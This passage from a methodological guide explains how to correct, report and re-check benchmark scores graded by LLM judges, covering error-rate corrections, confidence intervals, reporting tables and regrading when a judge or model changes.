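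Checking whether J differs between the two models helps but isn't enough. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the difference in J was within the margin of error for both judges, and the two models were nearly tied. The correction with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind under one judge and 5.7 under the other, and neither interval included zero.

The same problem can arise between successive versions of one system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using software tests as the standard. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, perhaps because those patches looked more convincing. These judges had no answer key either, but a better long-context model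 may also give more plausible wrong answers.

### When not to correct

A corrected score below 0 or above 1 is a clear sign of a problem, and cutting it off at 0% or 100% hides that. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative result when the judged score is below 1 − Sp, and a result above 1 when the judged score is above Se. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected scores on one dataset fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from three labeled answers. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

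*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had the opposite problem, with 30 of 35 corrected values above 1. But it applied the formula to the judges' accuracy instead of the share of answers they accepted. Used this way, the formula gives exactly 1 for any judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of items, however good or bad the judge is. These results therefore show the risk of correcting the wrong quantity and are only weak evidence against the correction itself.

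A human check as small as Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's contains too few wrong answers for a useful correction. When the check is that small, or when J is low, it is better to publish the raw score with the four counts and say that the correction is too uncertain. Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers rough thresholds for deciding whether a judge is worth using. They depend on the squared correlation between the judge's and people's grades, which for yes-or-no verdicts is

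ρ² = a(1 − a) × J² / [ p(1 − p) ]

A judge is worth using if it scores above about 0.4 and too poor to use if it scores below 0.2. The fire-safety judge scores 0.57. Arawjo's software also does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is a bare minimum, and is far too few to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

A significance test on uncorrected verdicts can only show that the judge scored two models differently. Arawjo found that such tests produce too many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people, so high agreement doesn't remove the need for correction.

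No formula can recover errors that the judge never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports no failures, correcting the count by dividing it by the judge's sensitivity still gives zero. The same could happen when a judge counts invented details in a long-context test, and only human grading can show whether a count of zero is correct.

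### What to report

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. NIST (the US standards agency) and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines recommending confidence intervals and measures against judge errors. For a long-context test graded by an LLM judge, readers need the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model and version, settings such as temperature, and date of grading |
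| Prompt | The full text, including examples, and whether each call contained one answer or several |
| Answer key | Version number, and any corrections since the last published results |
| Scoring rule | What partly correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn |
| Human-labeled sample | Number of answers from each tested model, how the tester chose them, who graded them and how often the graders agreed |
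| Error rates | The four counts for each tested model, with sensitivity, specificity and J |
| Score and interval | Raw and corrected scores, the method of correction, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers |
| Runs | How often each model answered each question, and how often the judge graded each answer |

Two sentences are enough to report the result for the example with 5,000 answers: "The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers. Accuracy is 72.0% (95% interval 68.5% to 75.5%) after correction with PPI++, using human labels for 300 of this model's answers chosen at random."

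Answers about the same document aren't independent, so the simple formulas give confidence intervals that are too narrow. A common solution is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, recalculates the score each time and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* drew whole papers this way and redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. A long-context tester can likewise draw whole documents. To compare two models, the tester should use the same documents for both in every draw.

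### When a new judge means regrading old answers

If old and new scores will appear in the same ranking, a tester who changes the judge's model, version, prompt or settings should regrade all the old answers. The old answers also need new scores if the answer key is corrected or the scoring rule changes. Otherwise a model can gain points without having changed, as one did when Artificial Analysis replaced its judge.

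Regrading takes little compute if the tester has kept the answers, because the tested models don't have to read the long texts again. The human labels also remain valid as long as the key and the grading rule stay the same. The new judge has to grade the labeled sample too, because the old judge's error rates don't apply to the new one. If the old answers are gone, the two judges' scores belong in separate tables. Scores corrected with each judge's own labels are still roughly comparable, but only within their intervals.

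A company can also change a model without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Since neither the answers nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the verdicts must come from the judge. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trial runs. A simpler test that many companies use raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs without a change when it was repeated after every new verdict. A tester who publishes results only a few times a year doesn't need continuous monitoring and can instead regrade the audit sample before each release. If that changes clearly more verdicts than an ordinary rerun does, the old answers need regrading too.

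A stable judge can still misgrade a new model's answers. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* points out that a fixed set of old answers can't reveal judging errors that only the new answers trigger. People therefore need to label some of each new model's answers, even if the judge hasn't changed.
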